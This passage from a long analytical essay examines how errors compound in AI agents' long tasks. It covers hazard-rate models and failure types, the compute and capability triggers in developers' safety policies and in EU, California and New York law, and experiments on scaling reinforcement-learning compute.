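It also reduces the effect of further gains in reliability. Halving this agent's error rate raises its success rate from 57% to 68%, whereas with independent errors the same improvement would raise it from 37% to 61%.

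METR's data show that results cluster by task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that when the same model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Many failures seem to come from something the model cannot do at all rather than from an occasional slip.

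Errors cluster within a run too. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of extended data analysis, attributed 52% of GPT-5.4's failures to problems specific to long tasks. The largest group across models was cascade errors, in which a model reasons correctly from an earlier result that is wrong. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), the small model Qwen3-8B kept a running count of records. After Serval changed one of its earlier counts, the model carried the wrong value forward in all 20 runs. When each message began with a reminder of the true count, the model corrected itself within two steps.

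If the first mistake ruins a task, the mistakes it causes don't affect success. Counting them separately understates the agent's per-step reliability before the first mistake. But if the agent could have repaired the first mistake, the mistakes that follow from it make the repair harder and lower the chance of success.

### Does the hazard change during a task?

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. He was persuaded by an independent refit of METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

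success = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

The number λ sets the time scale. With *k* = 1 the hazard is constant, with *k* below 1 it falls during the task, and with *k* above 1 it rises. The value of *k* was around 0.6 for the AI models and about 0.37 for humans. With these values, success rates are higher than in the half-life model on tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lower on shorter ones. With *k* = 0.6, the 80% horizon is only 15% of the 50% horizon.

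The value of *k* also determines how much a gain in reliability is worth. Halving the hazard throughout a task multiplies the length that an agent can complete, at any given success rate, by 2^(1/k):

- by 2 if the hazard is constant
- by 3.2 if *k* is 0.6
- by 1.4 if *k* is 2

A falling hazard would thus make the compounding argument stronger, and a rising one would weaken it.

Zhao objects that METR's curve cannot show that the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing each minute on half of all tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, it succeeds on 63% of ten-minute tasks. A single constant hazard would then imply 6% success on hour-long tasks, but the agent succeeds on 27%, nearly all of them easy. The hazard seems to fall, although it is constant within every task. Halving it in every task would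 only double the length of task the agent can complete at a given success rate. Ord had mentioned the possibility of such a mixture in a footnote to his first paper.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found median estimates of *k* for the strongest models of about 1.9 in one release and 2.6 in the other, which suggests a rising hazard. At those values, halving the hazard would lengthen the tasks a model can complete by only 30% to 40%. This result depends on assumptions, including that the first part of a long task is as hard as a short task.

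A model may also have no single hazard to estimate. In a 400-step bookkeeping exercise, Serval found that Qwen3-8B's error rate in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. Over the same runs, the model's counter made no errors in 8,000 steps.

### Long tasks are not just more of the same

Zhao used chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result fed into the next calculation, to test the assumption about the first part of a task. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. That is equivalent to raising the average error rate per step from about 0.6% to 1.4%. Most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. The drop was larger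 for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, when Zhao lengthened its problems from 48 steps to 96.

This makes success on long tasks less likely than p^n, because *p* falls as *n* grows. It also weakens the reanalysis of METR's data, because tasks that become harder as they get longer can look like tasks with a rising hazard. Neither of Zhao's models is near the frontier, and nobody has shown that METR's tasks behave this way.

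Other long tasks are easier than they look because *n* is smaller than the number of operations. Huang and colleagues distinguish a task's work, the number of operations it requires, from its depth, the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing its next commands. Renaming a thousand files takes a lot of work but has little depth, because an agent can do it with one short script. To estimate depth, the researchers told a model how many turns it had, stopped it at that limit, and recorded the smallest limit at which it passed the task. In four collections of automatically generated tasks, 94% of the tasks that a model could solve had a depth of three turns or fewer by this measure. Multiplying an error rate by the number of operations would greatly exaggerate the risk on such tasks.

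### How fixing failures lengthens tasks

Compounding offers a simple explanation for steady exponential growth in time horizons. An agent's error rate is the sum of the rates of many types of failure. Suppose the most common type spoils 0.8% of steps, the next 0.4%, the next 0.2%, and so on. Together they spoil 1.6% of steps, which gives a 50% length of about 43 steps. If developers eliminate the most common type, the total falls to 0.8% and the length doubles. Eliminating the next one doubles it again. Developers have reason to work in this order, because an agent that often fails within 40 steps seldom runs long enough for the rarer problems to appear.

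The growth in task length depends on how failures are distributed across types. If ten types of failure were equally common, eliminating the first would lengthen tasks by only 11%. Growth would speed up if developers eliminated types faster, or if one change in training removed many types at once.

There is some direct evidence that particular failures are disappearing. METR compared failed runs by GPT-4 and a later model, and found that the later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) found that in the first 40 steps of long runs, 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% of GPT-6 Astra's. Not every repetition is a mistake, since a programmer may run the same test many times, but GPT-6 Astra also solved one group of tasks in a median of 37 steps, compared with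 67 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fixing a single mistake can matter a great deal. In seven of the long runs studied by Pai and Xian, the model skipped rounds 40 to 47 of the 64-round MD5 calculation, and none of those runs succeeded. A setting in the surrounding software had a larger effect. The model could finish the calculation when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning available, but its success rate collapsed when the software removed that reasoning. The weights were the same in both cases, so a measure of training compute would have shown no scaling step.

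### Equal gains, unequal scaling steps

The hypothetical Heron went from two-hour programming jobs to six-hour ones. If a two-hour job takes 69 steps and the compounding formula holds, Heron's accuracy per step rose from 99% to about 99.67%. In a test of 200 separate steps, the old version would make about two errors on average and the new version fewer than one, so the developer could easily miss the change. The developer would need a far larger test, or tasks long enough for the errors to accumulate.

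Tests on long tasks can show no progress until an agent is close to succeeding. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent completes a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. At 99.9%, it succeeds more than a third of the time. If the task is a long intrusion into a computer network, a developer could test the old system a thousand times, see no successes, and have little warning that the next system could often succeed.

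A developer could see progress before the first success by recording how far each attempt got and how many errors the agent left unrepaired. To make a forecast from these records, the developer would still have to assume that the later steps resemble the early ones.

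## What company policies and laws count

A gate is a rule that requires evaluation, safeguards or permission once a measured quantity passes a set value. The choice of quantity shows which axes companies and legislators decided to track. In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers tied safety testing to multiples of effective compute. By mid-2026, all three had replaced the multiples with judgements about capability, while laws in Europe and the United States used fixed amounts of training compute.

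### The first company triggers

Anthropic (2023) set the earliest of the three triggers in version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorts models into safety levels, with stricter security and deployment requirements at each higher level. Anthropic committed to test for the next level's dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools.

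Anthropic paired the 4x interval with a 6x safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would have 4x as much effective compute by the next, which would leave it a factor of 1.5 (6/4) below the dangerous level. Training could continue within that margin while people ran the tests. Anthropic expected that higher safety levels might need tests at every 2x increase in effective compute.

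OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had the lowest multiple of effective compute. OpenAI planned to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with its *Frontier Safety Framework*, announced in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024). Google aimed to test its models after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that 6x corresponds to a model with roughly 2 to 2.5 times as many weights. The upper figure follows from the usual scaling rule, under which model size and the amount of training text grow equally. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so a sixfold increase makes the model √6, or about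 2.4, times as large. If better methods supply part of the 6x, the model grows less.

Google wanted its tests to give a warning before a model came within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical capability level. This buffer was the same size as the interval between tests. In the worst case, a model that narrowly avoided the warning would reach the critical level just as the next tests were due, leaving no margin for running them.

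### Growth on two axes at once

Anthropic and Google each had one trigger for effective compute and another for elapsed time, and neither company combined them. Suppose a developer under Google's rule raises effective compute by 5x and also does two months of reinforcement learning (RL) equivalent to another 4x. If the gains multiply, the step is 20x, which is more than three times the buffer, but neither trigger requires a test.

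Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed, which meant either a 4x increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic explained that it used calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. Six months of light fine-tuning therefore counted the same as six months in which a developer increased RL compute a hundredfold.

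In principle, effective compute could have covered RL too. Anthropic's 2023 definition included improvements to fine-tuning as well as pretraining, but its example measurement was loss on a test set, which RL does not improve. In 2025, Anthropic planned to use tests in areas such as coding and science, and to track them during pretraining. Gains from later training would again be measured by elapsed time.

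The hypothetical Heron has ten times as much RL on unchanged pretraining, so its effective compute, as measured during pretraining, did not change (1x). If the developer finished the extra RL within four months of its last comprehensive assessment, neither numerical condition in the 2025 policy would have required a new assessment, though the executive responsible for the policy could still have ordered one.

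### A buffer that nobody could confirm

Anthropic kept the three-month interval for about a year. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy updates page that it finished one round of tests three days late, and that the delay gave its teams time to improve their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing. The drawback is that a model has more time to improve between tests. If post-training gains were worth 3x every three months, a six-month interval would allow 9x.

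Anthropic also disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6x buffer, because it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. It had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

A developer can measure that a model has grown by 4x and still not know how much closer it is to, say, helping a novice make a biological weapon. This problem is more basic than the choice between 2x, 4x and 6x, because a multiple limits risk only if somebody knows how the dangerous ability changes over that range.

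### What replaced the multiples

OpenAI dropped its 2x trigger in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any AI agent that substantially extends the frontier, even if only OpenAI uses it
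- a change in how people can use an existing model, such as a significant new feature, that makes the old safety reports no longer reasonably applicable
- an incremental update or a distilled model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

The change log lists twelve key changes and does not mention the 2x trigger. But the introduction suggests a reason for abandoning it: advances in reasoning let OpenAI release better models more often, "without as much training as the previous paradigm". If a model can improve substantially without a doubling of compute, a test run only after compute doubles comes too late.

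Google also now decides when to test based on releases and capability. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), it assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. After a later post-training run, it checks whether the new version has materially changed, using the model's size, its origin, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. It does a full assessment if the change could undermine the reasons for considering the model's risk acceptable. Google also tries to test with suitable scaffolding and inference compute, and may test more often if progress is fast enough to make its safety buffer inadequate.

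A small step has to guarantee that earlier safety conclusions still hold, and these conditions come closer to testing that than any multiple does. OpenAI asks whether its old safety reports still apply, and Google asks whether its old justification still holds.

Anthropic kept its 4x trigger longest, then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has no compute multiple in its rules on timing. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an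 analysis.

Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, so its policy relies on arguments for safety. This leaves room for judgement, and Anthropic admits that one company's idea of a good argument may differ greatly from another's. Outsiders cannot easily check whether a model is "significantly more capable", but the old 4x criterion was also hard to check because it required the company's own scaling curves.

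The 2026 policy still uses effective compute to describe the speed of progress. It counts a doubling of the rate of progress as one sign that AI has automated AI research. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a year, so effective compute grows 9x. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so effective compute would grow 9 × 9, or 81x, in a year. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a comparable condition but measures progress in model generations. The condition is met if AI has produced a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months.

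Rules based on judgement can also cover changes that a single score would miss. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that new abilities such as extended reasoning or computer use may need their own assessment, even if the model looks weaker on traditional benchmarks.

The disadvantage, as with any output measure, is that the developer has to build the system first. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based that conclusion on several days of internal tests and on expert assessments. The check worked in that OpenAI noticed the possible risk before release. But by then it already had the model, and its own 2025 framework required safeguards against critical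 capabilities during development as well as at release.

### Fixed thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The total includes compute used before release for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, so it covers reinforcement learning.

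A developer above the threshold can contest the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose the risks the law covers. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of users. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

A separate Commission guideline, issued in July 2025, covers companies that modify someone else's model. A company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If another company had done Heron's extra RL, it would have used about 10^25 FLOP and stayed well below the threshold, even though the modified model could finish jobs three times as long. When the original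 developer makes the modification, the guideline treats it as further development of the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications. For example, a model trained with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 10^25 of RL has a total of 1.05 × 10^26, so it qualifies only because RL counts. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

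New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted a model only if spending on its compute was also high, and it covered some models distilled from a frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The 2026 amendments brought its definitions close to California's, including the $500 million revenue condition, and moved its start to January 2027.

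Companies now follow two kinds of rules at once. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European requirements, depends on their compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not. When OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

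The table shows how each axis affects whether a rule applies. An axis is "counted" if a number in the rule rises directly with it. It is "partly" counted if it matters only through elapsed time, test results or somebody's judgement.

| Rule | Pretraining compute | Better pretraining methods | RL compute | Inference compute | Tools and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2025 | counted | counted | partly | partly | partly |
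| OpenAI, 2023 | counted | counted | partly | partly | partly |
| Google, 2024 | counted | counted | partly | ignored | partly |
| OpenAI 2025, Google 2026, Anthropic 2026 | partly | partly | partly | partly | partly |
| EU AI Act | counted | partly | counted | partly | partly |
| California's SB 53 | counted | ignored | counted | ignored | ignored |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | counted | ignored | counted | ignored | ignored |

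The laws count RL more directly than the early company policies did, but they give a FLOP of RL the same weight as a FLOP of pretraining, so Heron's tenfold increase in RL compute raises its total by only 9%. If a FLOP of RL improves some abilities far more than a FLOP of pretraining does, the total greatly understates the size of the step.

A legal threshold also depends on the level of compute, whereas the early company triggers depended on growth since the last test. A step of 1.2x, from 9 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, brings a model under the Californian law, while a further step of 9x, to 10^27, crosses no other threshold.

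### Capable models below 10^26

A fixed compute threshold can miss capable models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a leading developer used less than 10^26 FLOP to train each of most of the models it released in a year. Those models would fall outside California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model, but they could still fall under the European law, whose threshold is ten times lower. For example, 5 × 10^25 FLOP is five times the European threshold and half the Californian one.

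This holds only if the developer's figures cover all training. If they cover only pretraining, some of the models could pass the 10^26 threshold once the developer adds RL, as California requires. A single model above the threshold would also make the company a frontier developer under the Californian law, but the duty to publish a report on release would apply only to the models that qualify. A company policy like Anthropic's does not depend on the threshold, so it would still require an analysis of a significantly more capable model that used less compute.

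Better methods could produce such a case. The 10^26 threshold appeared in President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. If efficiency grows 3x a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, a FLOP in late 2026 achieves as much as 27 did in late 2023. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would then match one trained with 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP using the 2023 methods, or 24 times the threshold. To keep the threshold at the same level of effective compute, legislators would have to lower it to about 3.7 × 10^24, below even the European figure.

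At a lower estimate of 1.6x a year, efficiency grows about 4x over three years, while at 10x a year it grows 1,000x. Legislators anticipated some of this, so the European Commission can revise its threshold, and California's law requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027.

### Why legislators use compute anyway

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts. Suppose it plans to run 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can do 10^15 operations a second but achieves 40% of that in practice. The run will use

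10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer therefore knows in advance that the European law will apply and the Californian one will not. A regulator can check the compute figure against records of chips, electricity and cloud bills without running the model. Nobody can check a benchmark score this way, and a developer could keep the score low by testing the model with poor tools or too little time to reason.

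Defenders of compute thresholds mostly intend them as a first filter. The threshold picks out a few developers and spares everyone else the cost of compliance, and more expensive tests then determine how dangerous each model is. Some error is tolerable if regulators can reach the models the filter misses in another way, as the Commission can. But the threshold does not measure how large the last scaling step was, and as methods improve, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will miss more of the models it was meant to catch.

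### Other things a rule could count

A rule could instead set a separate threshold for post-training. It might require new tests whenever RL compute quadruples, even if total compute barely changes, and Heron's tenfold increase in RL compute would trigger it. The rule would also need a minimum amount of compute to exempt small projects, because a hobbyist who goes from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP has also made a tenfold increase. Legislators would also have to decide which compute to count, because a developer could report a much smaller figure by leaving out the compute used to generate the model's attempts during RL.

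A law can also look at the developer instead of the model. California's $500 million revenue condition is a partial example, and the first version of the New York act used spending on compute, but both laws still require a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A law that relied only on the developer's spending would cover every important system the company builds, including a low-compute model that improved through RL or scaffolding, because work on any axis costs money. It would miss a small company that made a dangerous modification to a freely available model. It would also need a second rule for when to test, such as Anthropic's fixed schedule of reports or a judgement about capability, because a company's budget can stay the same while its models improve sharply.

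Developers could also disclose how they divide their compute, as Anthropic did in September 2026. Suppose a company doubles its total compute, cuts the share for pretraining from 50% to 30%, and raises the share for RL from 10% to 40%. Its pretraining compute grows 1.2x and its RL compute grows 8x. An outsider who saw only the total would report 2x. But allocation figures cover a company's work over a period of time, which can include failed experiments and several models. To estimate the size of one step, a regulator would also need to know how much of each kind of compute went into each model.

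## Experiments on reinforcement-learning compute

Experiments show that the gain from quadrupling reinforcement-learning (RL) compute depends heavily on how much RL the model has already had and on how the developer runs the training. A rule that required new tests whenever RL compute quadrupled would therefore be based on the mistaken assumption that each fourfold increase brings roughly the same gain.

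### Where the compute goes

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. In their standard set-up, the model wrote 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems per training step, with up to about 14,000 tokens per attempt. A program scored each attempt +1 if the final answer was right and −1 if it was wrong.

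The training procedure decides how strongly to reinforce each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is −0.5, so the reward for a right attempt (1) is 1.5 above average and the reward for a wrong one (−1) is 0.5 below. Right attempts are therefore reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, even though the attempts used compute.

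In the 80-chip runs, 64 chips generated attempts and 16 updated the weights, so a compute figure that left out generation would omit four-fifths of the GPU-hours.

### Why the FLOP are hard to count

RL compute is harder to estimate in advance than pretraining compute because it depends on the length of the attempts, which changes as the model learns. Grading can add to the total if the grader is a model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts grading as a separate use of compute, alongside model size, attempts and updates.

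Chip time is easier to record but hard to convert into FLOP, because chips are less efficient at writing attempts than at pretraining. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL to train R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. That is about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP at 5% of peak speed and 7.1 × 10^22 at 20%. Denain and Wu's appendix instead uses 1% to 10% for RL, which would reduce the lower estimate to 3.6 × 10^21.

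Researchers often avoid the conversion by reporting GPU-hours or training steps, so "ten times as much RL" may mean different things in two companies' announcements.

### What RL compute buys

In pretraining, a model can learn from every token. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimated that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An RL attempt that a program marks right or wrong provides at most one bit, however long it is. An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and the limit is a hundred times lower for an agent's task of a million tokens.

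Ord cautions that these are upper limits and that some bits are worth more than others. For example, knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, an account of a podcast discussion, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra made a similar point in September 2026. A model that imitates a worked solution has to match every token, including a lot of noise, while a model trained with RL gets feedback only on whether its answer was right.

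Ord expected RL to deepen the skills that developers train, with fewer gains elsewhere. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell.

On the same test, the number of attempts allowed can determine whether a scaling step in RL looks like progress or decline. In most cases, Cheng and colleagues' trained models solved more problems than the originals on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. RL seems to have narrowed the models' approaches. Over 16 attempts at a question, Qwen used an average of 3.2 distinct strategies before training and 2.7 after. On a planning task where the original Qwen rarely succeeded, however, training raised success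 both on the first attempt and within 1,024 attempts.

### An S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues tested their models every 100 steps on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They described the results with this equation:

score = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

Here C is RL compute and R0 is the starting score. A is the ceiling, the score the model approaches but never passes. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears the ceiling. It was usually fitted without the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when scores were often less regular.

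The type of curve affects the forecast. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to half of their longest run, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-curve correctly predicted that the model's score would level off at about 65%.

Some design choices raised the ceiling, and others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. The table gives the fitted values for four versions of the final recipe, ScaleRL.

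| Version | Ceiling (A) | Cmid, in GPU-hours | Steepness (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with an 8-billion-weight model | 61% | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| Longer attempts (32,000 tokens) | 64.5% | 11,272 | 1.89 |
| Larger batches (2,048 instead of 768) | 64.5% | 10,909 | 1.70 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 71% | 4,242 | 1.65 |

Longer attempts and larger batches slow the early gains but raise the ceiling, so a developer that compared short runs would pick the wrong version. The formula for turning grades into weight updates and the numerical precision also affected the ceiling. In an earlier recipe, doing the model's final calculation with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. An outsider who knew only the compute of those two runs would have had no reason to expect different results.

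Other choices, such as how to scale the rewards or average the updates, mainly affected efficiency. Having some chips generate attempts while others update the weights also mainly affected efficiency, because it reduced idle time. But a choice that matters in one recipe may not matter in another. When Khatri and colleagues reversed ScaleRL's choices one at a time, including the use of more precise numbers, most ceilings stayed within the two-point margin of error.

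### How well small runs predicted large ones

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and the next 50,000 followed it closely. For the larger model's run, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two to three times the compute used for fitting, whereas Khatri and colleagues report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

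The forecasts were also for the same model and recipe, on problems like those in training. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. Less stable recipes can also break down. One based on DeepSeek's method became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many attempts were running into the length limit.

Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts in other domains by fitting curves to the first 200 training steps and comparing them with results up to step 350, at nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Small runs may be more useful for choosing settings than for forecasting performance. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the best model size, batch size and learning rate change predictably with compute, which helps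 a developer plan a large run but doesn't show which new abilities it will produce.

### Why 4x is not a fixed amount of progress

Suppose a model starts at 30% and follows the curve for larger batches in the table above. Its developer increases RL compute fourfold at each step:

| RL compute, in GPU-hours | Score | Gain from the last 4x |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 33% | – |
| 10,000 | 46% | 13 points |
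| 40,000 | 61% | 15 points |
| 160,000 | 64% | 3 points |
| 640,000 | 64.5% | 0.3 points |

The last two rows extend the curve beyond Khatri and colleagues' longest run. To gain three points, the developer needs about 1.2x as much compute when starting from 10,000 GPU-hours, but 4x as much when starting from 40,000. A rule requiring new tests at every 4x increase in compute would allow a large change between tests in the middle of the curve and require tests after almost no change near the top.

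The gains near the top are small on this set of problems, but the model might still be improving quickly on harder ones. If the ceiling were close to 100%, even a small gain could matter a great deal on long tasks, where errors compound. Scores on single tasks can also change much faster than the average. Charlie O'Neill, who works on model training at Baseten, said in the podcast discussion that a model may jump from 0.5% to 90% on one task while the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly.

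A fixed multiple would be a better unit if scores rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, since each 4x would then bring the same gain. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this kind of growth over its new model's training steps, along with smooth improvement on tasks not used in training. But the middle of an S-curve also looks straight. Cheng and colleagues found that a straight line and an S-curve fitted their early results almost equally well and separated only later. A run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on mathematics and code flattened like the S-curve. A developer partway through a run may therefore be unable to tell whether the next 4x will raise scores as much as the last.

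### Ord's case that RL scales poorly

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, rise with compute. Increasing inference compute by about 100x raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is about half as steep, so RL compute would have to grow by about 10,000x to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

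By the same rule, a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth about three times as much inference compute. Later models seemed to fit this rule, since o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance. The hypothetical Heron's tenfold increase in RL compute was therefore worth about three times as much reasoning time, on top of the actual doubling of its time limit.

Ord also argued that RL helps mostly by teaching models to use longer reasoning. In one early example, the trained model could use about 30 times as many tokens, and this longer reasoning contributed more than the improvement at a fixed length. RL is a one-time cost for the developer, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every run.

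More speculatively, he estimated that RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation, a gain that used to take about 100x more pretraining compute.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference is often the cheaper way to improve on tasks a model can already do, but calls the evidence on RL limited. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of its charts, and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of a common older method, although their experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3.

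RL can also let a model do tasks that it previously could not do with any amount of inference. One commenter on a forum copy of *How well does RL scale?* asked whether the purely pretrained version of Grok 4, a model from xAI, could match the finished model if it ran 100 times longer. If it could not, there is no exchange rate between RL and inference for those tasks. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning productive, but maintained that most of RL's benefit comes from the longer reasoning.

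Another commenter questioned whether the small amount of information in each RL attempt could explain the shallow slope. If RL were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift sideways but keep the same slope. The curve would flatten only if efficiency kept falling during training.

Ord accepted this and suggested that longer attempts might be part of the cause. While DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the average attempt grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100x more compute gives only 10x more steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves its slope against the logarithm of compute. Ord noted that this depends on several assumptions. Developers can also limit the growth in length.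 Meta penalised long reasoning while training Muse Spark, and on some tests the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens before lengthening its answers again.

### Was the boost a one-time event?

RL compute could grow quickly because it started low. If it rises from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, as Heron's did, total training compute increases by only 9%. The next tenfold increase makes RL compute equal to pretraining compute and raises the total by 1.8x, and the one after that raises it by 5.5x. In October 2025 Ord thought that the leading companies were close to equal spending on the two, and that RL compute could not keep growing quickly for much longer without a large increase in the total. On this view, progress would speed up while RL caught up with pretraining and then slow down.

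The timing of the acceleration fits the first half of this argument. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth rate of its capability index nearly doubled in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to RL. In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that each company's progress sped up once, by about twofold, with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale RL may have reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* says that the speed-up may not extend to tasks that are hard to check, as one would expect if RL caused it.

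There is less evidence of the predicted slowdown. According to nostalgebraist, both companies roughly kept to the faster pace after speeding up. RL has also continued to help after its compute matched that of pretraining. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* describes a coding model that the company made by increasing RL 20x on the same pretrained model, until post-training used more compute than pretraining had. The model's score on Cursor's internal coding benchmark kept rising. This is one company's result on one kind of work, and it does not show that the gains took as little compute as before.

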